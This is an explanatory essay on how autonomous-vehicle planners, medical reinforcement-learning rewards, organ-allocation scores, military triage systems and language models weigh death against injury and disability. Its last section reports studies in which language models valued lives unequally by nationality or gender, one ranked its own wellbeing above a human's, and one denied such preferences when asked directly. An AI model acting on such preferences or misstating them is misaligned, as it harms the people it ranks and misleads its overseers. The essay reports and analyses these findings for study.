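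Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm as the probability of an injury at level 3 or above. They decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, but their measure implies an answer, because it gives levels 1 and 2 a weight of 0 and everything from a serious injury to death a weight of 1.

Often this makes little difference, because a faster impact raises the chance of every serious outcome. But imagine two collisions that each carry a 30% chance of an injury at level 3 or above. The first has a 29% chance of a level 3 injury and a 1% chance of death, while the second has a 20% chance of a level 3 injury and a 10% chance of death. The planner rates them equally. With the regulators' fractions, the first equals 0.29 × 0.105 + 0.01 = 0.040 equivalent deaths and the second equals 0.20 × 0.105 + 0.10 = 0.121, about three times as many.

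### Four principles in one cost

Before comparing costs, the planner sets aside any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless nothing better is available. It won't overtake a cyclist at too high a risk if it can stay behind. The remaining trajectories get a cost for risk, comfort and progress, and the part for risk combines four principles:

- the average risk to everyone nearby, which should be low
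- the differences between people's risks, which should be small
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely
- a discount on the risk to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule

Lowering the average risk and narrowing the gap in risk between people can favor different paths. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist 0.009, while another gives both 0.006. The first path has the lower average, 0.005 against 0.006, but its gap is 0.008 and the second path's is zero. If the car weights the average and the gap equally, they add up to 0.013 for the first path and 0.006 for the second, so it takes the second. This lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the total risk by 20%.

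Many people would accept that, but the same formula can also raise one person's risk without making anyone safer, which is harder to accept. Let the passenger's risk be 0.001 and the cyclist's 0.005, and let another path raise the passenger's risk to 0.005 while leaving the cyclist's unchanged. The average rises from 0.003 to 0.005, but the gap falls from 0.004 to zero, so the cost falls from 0.007 to 0.005. If the two paths are otherwise alike, the planner chooses the second, which puts the passenger in more danger and benefits no one. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. A smaller weight on equality would prevent it here.

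The term for the greatest harm has a similar problem of scale. Harms are often much larger numbers than risks, because a risk is a harm multiplied by the low probability of a crash. To shrink the term, Geisslinger and colleagues raise the harm to a power, but they don't specify its value. If the greatest harm is 0.6, a power of 1 adds 0.6 to the cost function, which outweighs all the other terms, while a power of 10 adds about 0.006.

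The discount for responsibility could work against disabled people, even though the planner uses no information about age, sex or health. A pedestrian with a walking difficulty may still be on the crossing when the light changes, and on camera this can look like ignoring the signal. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. They keep the discount below 100%, so the planner always gives some weight to the person's safety.

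Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than with the selfish planner, while the risks to the car were similar. The accident results were less clear, because there were few accidents and the total harm to people outside the car was about the same as with the selfish planner. The other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

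Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that some of the principles come from other contexts and can directly oppose one another. The two examples above support at least the claim that the principles can oppose one another.

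Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the planner estimates risk only from the car's own information. A driver with the car in their blind spot can't predict what it will do, so a manoeuvre with a low estimated risk may still be dangerous for them. The researchers' own planner averages the car's estimate with the risk as each other road user would see it. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than under a selfish planner, and the risk to each of the others fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that used only the risk as other road users would see it did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. The figures depend on uncertainty levels that the researchers assigned by hand, and they measure modelled risk, so they don't show how many injuries the planner would prevent.

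### What happens when the curve gets steeper

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, wanted a car to avoid the worst outcomes above all. They divided collisions into five severity levels, which are not AIS levels, and gave level *n* a weight of (*n*!)², where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Level 4, for example, has a weight of (1 × 2 × 3 × 4)² = 576. The five weights are 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. The planner multiplies the weight by the number of people affected and steers towards the lower total.

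Suppose a car can't stop in time. If it hits a barrier, its one passenger will suffer a level 5 injury. If it swerves, three pedestrians will each suffer a level 4 injury. The table treats the levels as if they were AIS levels, purely to compare the curves:

| Cost curve | Barrier | Pedestrians | Chosen path | Level 4 injuries equal to one at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level number | 5 | 12 | Barrier | 1.25 |
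| Regulators' fractions | 0.593 | 0.798 | Barrier | 2.2 |
| Factorial squared | 14,400 | 1,728 | Pedestrians | 25 |

All three planners rank the injuries in the same order of severity and add them up. But the planner with the steepest curve steers the car into the pedestrians, and would do so for any group of up to 24 pedestrians.

A steep curve is an odd way to give priority to the worst injury. That priority sounds humane, and someone who doubts that many lesser harms can outweigh a grave one may welcome it, but the curve still lets 25 severe injuries, or 14,400 minor ones, equal one critical injury. It also makes a planner very sensitive to remote dangers. A 1% chance of a level 5 injury scores 144, as much as four certain level 3 injuries. With the regulators' fractions, one certain level 3 injury is as bad as an 18% chance of a level 5 injury.

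An example by Pickering and Burnham shows that small errors can decide who gets hurt. A car with two occupants must hit either a barrier or two pedestrians. They give costs of 390.2 for hitting the barrier and 476.4 for hitting the pedestrians, so the car hits the barrier. But their formula gives about 417 for each occupant, or 834 for both, so a car that followed it would hit the pedestrians.

### Asking the public who should be spared

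The *Moral Machine*, an online survey by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to find out what people want from automated cars. It showed people an unavoidable crash and asked whom the car should spare. It collected almost 40 million decisions from around the world, according to the science news service Scimex. People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The survey also varied the characters' sex, fitness and social status.

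It is almost no help in comparing injury with death, because it is about who survives. Someone who would save three strangers rather than one may have no view on whether to save one stranger or prevent three spinal injuries.

Critics also object that the participants chose to take part and were not a representative sample. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that when people could also choose to have the car treat everyone equally, most did. Real driving software also works with probabilities. It can't predict with certainty that swerving will kill a doctor, and may not even be able to predict with certainty that the car will hit anyone. Geisslinger and colleagues follow a European Commission expert group in treating dilemmas as extreme cases of the more ordinary question of how much risk to impose on each person.

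Paulo and Kirchmair don't think this gets rid of the moral choice. In a review of their book on regulating these dilemmas, Hölzer (2025, *Enter Technico*) describes its message, that the public has to decide whom cars should save, as a hard pill to swallow. The levelling-down example shows they are right that someone has to set the weights, but a vote on dramatic crashes is a poor way to choose a weight for equality or the power in a formula. People may also want one rule for everybody and another for themselves. An early survey that Pickering and Burnham cite found 75% in favour of the path with the fewest deaths, while Geisslinger and colleagues point to evidence that passengers have an incentive to choose a car that protects them at all costs.

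In 2017, before the Moral Machine results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. One rule forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, which excludes some of the comparisons in the Moral Machine. The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

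"Physical or mental constitution" covers disability, so a car may not give a wheelchair user less protection because their health is already poor. The rule is much less clear about weighting outcomes. A planner that counts a spinal injury as 0.593 of a death applies that weight to everyone. But reducing "the number of injuries" might mean counting a broken wrist the same as a broken neck, and the commission gave no scale for comparing injuries.

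The rule could also stop a car from acting on accurate predictions. Pickering and Burnham list age among the things that affect a pedestrian's survival, although they leave it out of their model. An older person is more likely to die from the same impact, so a car that estimated age could give older pedestrians more room. The ban on distinctions by age was meant to exclude a preference for the young, but read strictly, it would also rule out this protection in an unavoidable crash.

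### Cars on public roads

Regulators use their fractions to judge proposed rules, and FMCSA does not describe using them to steer a vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the designers of automated vehicles are still mainly responsible for balancing safety, efficiency and ethics. Both their team and Geisslinger's ran their planners only in simulation, so their results don't show which weights commercial cars use.

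Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a different approach in 2017, with rules meant to keep a car from ever being to blame for a crash. Rules about safe distances and rights of way can largely achieve this without a scale of injuries. But when someone else's mistake makes a collision unavoidable, the aim of avoiding blame is not enough to decide between a likely death and several likely spinal injuries.

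A commercial planner could also have an implicit weight, which might show in ordinary driving before any crash. For example, a car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming truck might move 20 centimetres towards the truck, lowering the cyclist's risk of death by one in a billion and raising its passenger's risk of a severe injury by three in a billion. If the car minimises expected harm, it is treating the injury as less than a third as bad as the death. The regulators' fraction of 0.266 would support the move, but not if the passenger's added risk were five in a billion, because 5 × 0.266 = 1.33, which is more than 1. An outsider could film the move, but would need the car's own risk estimates to work out the weight.

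## What do algorithms for organ allocation and medical triage optimise?

Researchers who build medical software usually publish its *objective*, the quantity that the program is designed to maximise, whereas outsiders can only guess at the weights in a commercial car's software. Any outcome left out of the objective has a weight of zero, however much patients care about it.

### Rewarding survival alone

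In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns which actions earn the most points, called the reward. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes an early and influential medical example, the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 17,083 admissions to American intensive care units. For every four hours of a patient's stay, it recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The program earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

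Suppose 90% of patients survive on a low dose of vasopressors, all in good health. On a high dose 91% survive, but half of the survivors lose a leg because the drug cuts off its blood supply. The expected rewards are:

- Low dose: 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = 80
- High dose: 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 100 = 82

The program recommends the high dose, and would still recommend it if every survivor lost a leg. A disability weight above about 0.022 for the amputation would reverse that choice. Even the Global Burden of Disease study's very low weight of 0.039 for someone with an artificial leg would reverse it.

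These numbers are invented, but high doses of vasopressors do sometimes damage fingers, toes and limbs. The AI Clinician would have given the drugs 30% of the time, while the patients' doctors gave them 17% of the time. Its designers compared only death rates, so the results don't show the survivors' condition.

A reward that arrives only at the end of a stay also gives the program little to learn from, so some designers add points during the stay when a patient's SOFA score for organ failure improves. This gives kidney damage some weight, but a lost leg still has none. The misleading points Jun got for being unable to speak would do little harm here, because they stay the same whichever drug Jun receives.

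### Adding recovery to the reward

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, object that survival-only rewards treat all survivors as alike. They had a language model read the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital and score each patient's course:

| Score | Course of the illness |
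|---|---|
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |
| 4 | Survived with a partial recovery and lasting limitations |
| 3 | Survived with severe unresolved complications |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |

On a sample of 150 summaries, the model agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. A second program then learned to give higher rewards for treating patients with higher scores.

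The scale contains implicit disability weights. If its steps are equal and a score of 2 counts as death, a partial recovery has a weight of 0.33, because it is a third of the way from good health to death, and a score of 3 has a weight of 0.67. If a score of 1 counts as death instead, the weights are 0.25 and 0.50. The training method encourages equal steps by requiring a larger difference in reward between patients whose scores are further apart, but it doesn't guarantee them. The scale also ranks a long death above a rapid one, which some patients would dispute.

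A patient's pre-existing disability could distort the scores. The language model received each patient's dialysis status before and after intensive care, so it could recognise old kidney failure. It received no such information about paralysis, although the summary might mention it. If a paralysed patient recovered fully from sepsis but scored 4 for "functional limitations", the treatment would look less successful than it was.

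Tan and colleagues tested the resulting program on old records by checking how patients fared when their doctors had treated them much as the program would have. Closer agreement between doctor and program was associated with fewer deaths, about as strongly as for a program rewarded only for survival. It was also associated with more days free of life support, more strongly than for programs trained with any of the other rewards they tried. These results are encouraging, but doctors and programs may agree more often on patients who are easier to treat.

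Other designers use QALYs directly. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose blood-pressure drugs for simulated Americans in their early fifties. Each year's reward is the utility of the patient's health, which falls after a heart attack or stroke, minus 0.002 for each drug taken at full dose and 0.001 for each taken at half dose. A full-dose drug taken for 30 years therefore subtracts 0.06 QALYs, or about 22 days of healthy life, before discounting. The program should prescribe it only if the expected health benefit is larger.

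Harris's objection to QALYs doesn't apply to this choice, because the patient isn't competing with anyone for the pills. But the program has a different problem, because it uses the same figure for everybody. Someone who minds taking pills ten times as much as the figure implies should want about 220 days of benefit from the same drug, and a doctor could learn this by asking the patient.

Changing a weight after training can be difficult. *EHR-MPC* (2026) compares another sepsis system with standard programs that had to be fully retrained for each new objective. The researchers therefore trained separate standard programs for survival and for lower SOFA scores. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) gives the example of a reward with a weight of 0.7 on survival and 0.3 on a short hospital stay. A program trained on that reward can't serve a hospital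 that prefers equal weights. Multi-objective methods avoid this problem by learning a range of policies, from which the hospital can choose later.

Such weights also can't be interpreted without their units. If 30 days in hospital count as one unit, each day adds 0.3 ÷ 30 = 0.01 penalty points, and 70 days are as bad as a death. If the unit is 100 days, 233 days are as bad as a death. A programmer could therefore set the trade-off by choosing the unit, even if a committee had debated and chosen the weights of 0.7 and 0.3. With either unit, patients whose disability slows their recovery add more penalty points.

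### Britain's liver score

Organ allocation is further along than treatment advice, because formulas already decide who gets an offer. Since March 2018 the UK has offered most livers from donors who died of brain death to named patients across the country. Before that, hospitals near the donor usually got the liver and chose the recipient themselves. The most urgent patients still come first, as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains. Adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer then compete on their Transplant Benefit Score:

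score = expected days alive with the transplant − expected days alive without it

Both numbers are capped at five years, or 1,826 days. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations that compared this objective with treating those in greatest need and with treating those likely to live longest afterwards. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall.

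The patient's age is one of the facts that the model uses to predict survival, and the score has tended to favour older patients. Modelling based on patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit gave these median figures for two groups whose liver disease was equally severe:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
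| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients score higher because the model predicts that they will die sooner without a transplant. The five-year limit also excludes later survival, which is the main advantage of treating someone young. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live nine months without one and 15 years with one. Within five years, the younger patient gains 2.5 years and the older one 4.25. Over their whole lives, the younger patient gains 32.5 years and the older one 14.25.

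TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. That gap alone doesn't show that the score is unfair, because someone with nine months to live has a more urgent claim than someone with more than two years, who may get a liver later. Death rates on the waiting list also became more equal across age groups after 2018. The five-year limit is harder to defend. The designers chose it because they lacked longer-term data, and it now works as a moral rule that years after the fifth don't count.

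Evidence that the scheme achieves its main aim is mixed. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found fewer deaths on the waiting list and better survival after listing in the scheme's first two years. NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers a longer period. Under the scheme, between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year they joined the list, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The early improvement has therefore not held in every year, though the pandemic makes the comparison difficult.

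*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) called for more transparency about how the score works. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the model in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of already being in hospital from the scores of patients without cancer. Statisticians had found that this factor helped to predict survival, so its removal shows that even the forecasting part of a score can involve a policy decision.

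The score also counts every day alive as a full day, whatever the patient's health. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, asks for quality of life on the waiting list to count. One patient described constant itching that made sleep and work impossible. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide while waiting.

Adding quality of life would narrow the gap between the age groups from 624 days to 263 if patients had a utility of 0.4 while waiting and 0.9 after a transplant. The expected gain would then be about 1,071 healthy days for the younger group and 1,334 for the older one. But multiplying every day by its utility would also lower the priority of a candidate like Omar, whose paralysis a new liver wouldn't change. Counting days in full and adding only the improvement in quality of life from the transplant, as health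 years in total does, would help the patient with the itch without penalising Omar.

Britain already makes one exception, without using a utility, for patients who need a liver transplant mainly because of symptoms such as itching that the usual measures of severity miss. These patients have their own queue, and a random draw sends it about 10% of the livers for non-urgent adults. The fixed share implicitly gives weight to suffering and is easier to explain than a term in a formula, but it doesn't increase if the number of these patients grows.

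### Turning people's choices into weights

American transplant officials already rank lung patients by a weighted sum of attributes and are considering the same for hearts. To set the weights, they have asked volunteers which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues argue that people should be asked about outcomes instead, because few know how giving distance more weight would change the number of deaths. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, then used a program to find the rules that best achieve the preferred results.

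In one such comparison, option B gives 0.7 more years of life per donated heart than option A and results in 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but also 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose A or B, or say they were too close to call. An algorithm used each person's answers to about 40 questions to work out how much weight they gave to six objectives.

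The table shows the average weights and the simulated results for April to December 2019 under the rules then in force, under a rule that only maximises years of life, and under a program trained on the weights. "Hard to match" means patients with blood type O or antibodies that rule out many donors.

| Objective | Weight | Existing rules | Years of life only | Trained on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
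| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
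| Overall score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

Zilberstein and colleagues report that the trained program reached 95% of the best score possible with perfect knowledge of the future, while the existing rules reached 66%. Most of that improvement has little to do with the survey, because maximising years of life alone raises the score by 0.122 and using all six weights adds only another 0.011. But the small weights did help disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 5.4 percentage points higher under the trained program than under the years-of-life rule. The trained program gained about 0.1 fewer years of life per heart than that rule.

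Each objective runs from 0 to 1 across a chosen range. The weights of 0.37 for years of life and 0.09 for the transplant rate therefore mean that moving years of life across its whole range matters about four times as much as doing the same for the transplant rate. They are not evidence that people value a disadvantaged patient a quarter as much as anyone else.

Only 26 people completed the survey, all from academic communities, and they disagreed widely. The weights for hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. This suggests that a few people cared a lot about this group and many hardly cared at all, so the average represents neither view.

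None of the six objectives measures health after the transplant, so Rosa and Omar would count equally because each would gain ten years. A candidate whose disability shortens their life would count for less. Participants could not object to this, because no question mentioned disability.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to talk through who should get a kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, someone might think life expectancy matters only up to ten more years. They would treat 25 years and 30 as equal, but a weighted sum that gives eight years a higher score than three must also give 30 a higher score than 25.

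Participants also simplified hard cases by ignoring some facts. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, sometimes because they wanted to know more about the patients. A program that records only the final choice can't distinguish a firm conviction from a guess. Most participants thought AI could be useful here, but 17 of the 20 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

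The heart study seems to suggest the opposite. Its weighted sums predicted 76% of participants' answers to new questions, and language models that had read people's written explanations did no better. But the comparison with language models covered only 13 people, with ten questions each. The weighted sums got 82.3% right and the best language model 79.2%, a difference of four answers out of 130. The questions also concerned national statistics, where thresholds may matter less than they do between two patients. A weighted sum may be a reasonable summary of what people want from a transplant system but still a poor model of how they would choose between Rosa and Omar.

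### Matching a system to one medic

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has tried fitting software to individuals instead of averaging their views. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as building battlefield triage systems that share the decision-making traits of trusted humans. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to hand over difficult decisions to the system.

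McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results for four attributes:

- **Merit focus:** how far a medic's priorities depend on whether patients are to blame for what happened
- **Affiliation focus:** how far the medic favours patients close to their own unit
- **Personal safety:** how far the medic puts their own safety first
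- **Search or stay:** whether the medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating those already found

The 64 military medical participants, mostly combat medics, first made decisions that revealed their own attributes. They then reviewed decisions by systems that matched them closely or badly, and by an unadjusted baseline system. When they had to delegate to either the closely matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. They also tended to trust systems more when they agreed with them more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so agreement accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

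British and American scientists ran related trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the British defence laboratory Dstl in March 2026, these trials kept merit and affiliation and added the potential quality of patients' lives and the quantity of life. Medics reviewed decisions presented as another medic's and said whether they would delegate to that colleague. They learned only afterwards that the colleague was an AI. Dstl gave no figures for the results.

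A system that agrees with a medic does have some value. A medic who shares the system's priorities can anticipate what it will do, notice when it goes wrong, and take responsibility for relying on it. In an emergency with too many casualties, such a system could also allow an experienced medic's judgement to be applied to more patients. A medic working alone already makes these choices, so the software may not reduce patients' say in them.

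But the 85% figure can't show that the matched system made better decisions for the casualties, because they didn't choose the medic and the scenarios deliberately had no correct answer. The system may even apply priorities that a medic has no right to use. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment, so a medic can't favour their own unit when injuries are equally urgent.

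Judgements about quality of life raise the same problem for disabled casualties. The trauma staff surveyed in 1994 were far more pessimistic about life after a severe spinal cord injury than the survivors were. A system matched to a typical member of that staff would give low priority to people facing paralysis, and the staff would probably trust it more for doing so. If an army used that system at every aid station, a casualty it ranked last would have no chance of reaching a medic who would judge the case differently.

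## What trade-offs between lives and health do language models make?

Unlike a transplant score, a general-purpose language model has no published formula for trading lives against health, and nobody has matched it to one medic's priorities. Researchers therefore have to infer its trade-offs from its choices.

### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, give a model two short descriptions of the world, ask which it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask each question in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out. They then estimate a utility for each outcome in much the same way as the Global Burden of Disease researchers turned "who is healthier?" into a scale:

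probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve.

To find an exchange rate, the researchers ask about different quantities of each good, such as *N* lives saved in a particular country, and fit a curve:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

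The number *b* is the utility of a single unit, and *a* is how quickly utility rises with quantity. Two quantities are an even trade when their utilities are equal:

*a*₁ ln *N*₁ + *b*₁ = *a*₂ ln *N*₂ + *b*₂

Suppose a model's choices give *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 for deaths prevented, and *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1.4 for cases of paraplegia prevented. Preventing one death has a utility of 3. Preventing *N* cases of paraplegia has the same utility when 0.8 ln *N* + 1.4 = 3, so ln *N* is 2 and *N* is about 7.4. If everyone has the same number of years left, this implies a disability weight for paraplegia of 1 ÷ 7.4, or about 0.14.

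The rate can change with the numbers involved. Preventing 100 deaths has a utility of 7.6, the same as preventing about 2,340 cases of paraplegia. That is 23 cases per death, so the implied weight falls to 0.04. There would be a single weight only if both goods had the same *a*. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 also adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000, whereas DALYs count each additional life in full.

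### Lives in different countries

Mazeika and colleagues highlight exchange rates between people rather than between health conditions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also ranked its own wellbeing, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that asking the same model directly may produce a denial that it prefers one country's people, so asking a model about its principles is a poor way to check its choices.

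Each question appears in both orders, so a model that values all lives equally should split its answers evenly, even when forced to choose. This makes it less likely that forcing an answer created the pattern. Tie-breaking can't easily explain a rate of ten to one either, because a model that used nationality only to break ties would switch as soon as the other option saved more people. The exception is if the quantities tested were very far apart.

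White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) tested 15 models on more than 1.35 million forced life-or-death choices. In one scenario, *Factory Robot*, the model can save three of four workers from an explosion and is ordered to pick someone without deflecting. Russian workers died 36% more often than they would have if everyone had an equal chance, and Nigerian workers died least often. A forced choice is fairly realistic for triage, because a program that ranks patients for a ventilator has to put somebody last, but a chatbot in ordinary use might refuse to choose.

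Later work has found similar patterns. The pseudonymous writer Arctotherium (2025) reported in Pirate Wires, an opinionated outlet, that most models valued the lives of white people, men and immigration officers less, and that only Grok treated the groups equally. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, mostly about saving lives of different nationalities, religions or animal species. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing.

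Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing the prompts.

| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | How often the first entry won |
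|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The models could produce better or worse work, but the outcomes they ranked highly had no detectable effect on its quality. This is evidence against the rankings being hidden goals. It is less reassuring for triage, where the model's choice directly determines who gets priority.

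### The same question in a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exchange rates depend on the task a model is doing when it makes the choice. Five models compared 50 outcomes when asked directly, and again while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings.

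The distances between outcomes changed much more. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, rather than solving for numbers of people. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For pairs that compared a sum of money with a human life, it was about 1.9 times the lowest. If the ratio between paraplegia and death varied by a factor of 2.47 around a weight of 0.25, it would run from about 0.16 to 0.39. A model could then choose one operation for a patient in a school essay and the other in a news article.

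Rankings within the category of human life were among the least stable. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other three settings.

The prices models set for a user's discomfort are even less stable. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six older models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether to accept money for putting the user through something unpleasant. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, Llama 3.3 accepted about €1, GPT-4o about €149, and Mixtral refused even €1,000. For an hour's wait, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user wrote in the first person. Llama's price rose from about €1 to more than €1,000 when the prompt was in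 Chinese.

### Do models choose as people would?

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans the same pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long. The stories varied in age at death, income, working conditions and other details. The Americans said which life they would prefer for themselves, and the model had to choose as a person would. The study tests how well a model predicts human preferences, which is a different question from Mazeika and colleagues'.

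GPT-5.4 was good at identifying which option most people preferred. Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person was higher, at 0.33 when the model answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first, partly because people are less consistent than the model. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, their two answers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the model answering at once. After allowing for people's inconsistency, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference for 86% to 92% of pairs.

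The study also measured how much each feature of a life mattered relative to income. Dividing the published coefficients gives these figures, with the Americans' answers set to 1:

| Feature | Americans | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Hardship at work | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

The differences in the middle column could be due to chance, but the model that reasoned first clearly gave more weight to a long life than people did. A hospital that turned on reasoning to get more careful advice might also change the trade-off behind that advice.

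The results for health are much weaker. Some stories included a sentence saying that the person had been in good health before any final illness. This sentence had no clear effect on the Americans' choices, so there was no reliable human figure to compare with the model's. It also doesn't describe a disability. Even close agreement with the public wouldn't show that a model's weight for paraplegia was good, because that weight would also reflect the public's mistakes about life with paralysis.

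In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models judge the harm a mistake would cause. The judges looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. Across 1,500 questions, the combined ranking from 25 graduate students had a correlation of 0.71 with the combined ranking from several language models. The two groups agreed fairly well on order, but as with disability weights from different countries, this is little evidence about whether they agree on how many times worse one outcome is than another.

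Models also don't reliably act on such judgements. In the benchmark's scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, a needless refusal loses 2 and a wrong answer loses *L*, which depends on the harm. On a question that has an answer, a model should therefore respond only if its chance of being right is at least (*L* − 2) ÷ (1 + *L*), or 86% when *L* is 20. When Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk before answering, two scored clearly better and the other two hardly improved.

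### Changing one detail about a patient

Some hospitals are trying out language models as an aid to emergency triage. Auditors test these models by submitting the same patient record twice with one detail changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 patient records from a Boston emergency department, changing only the patient's gender and first name. Each model assigned each version one of five levels of urgency. The two versions received different levels in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the most consistent model, and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

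A high rate of change doesn't necessarily disadvantage one group. Nemotron's changes favoured men and women about equally, so the model was mostly erratic. But DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.34 times as often.

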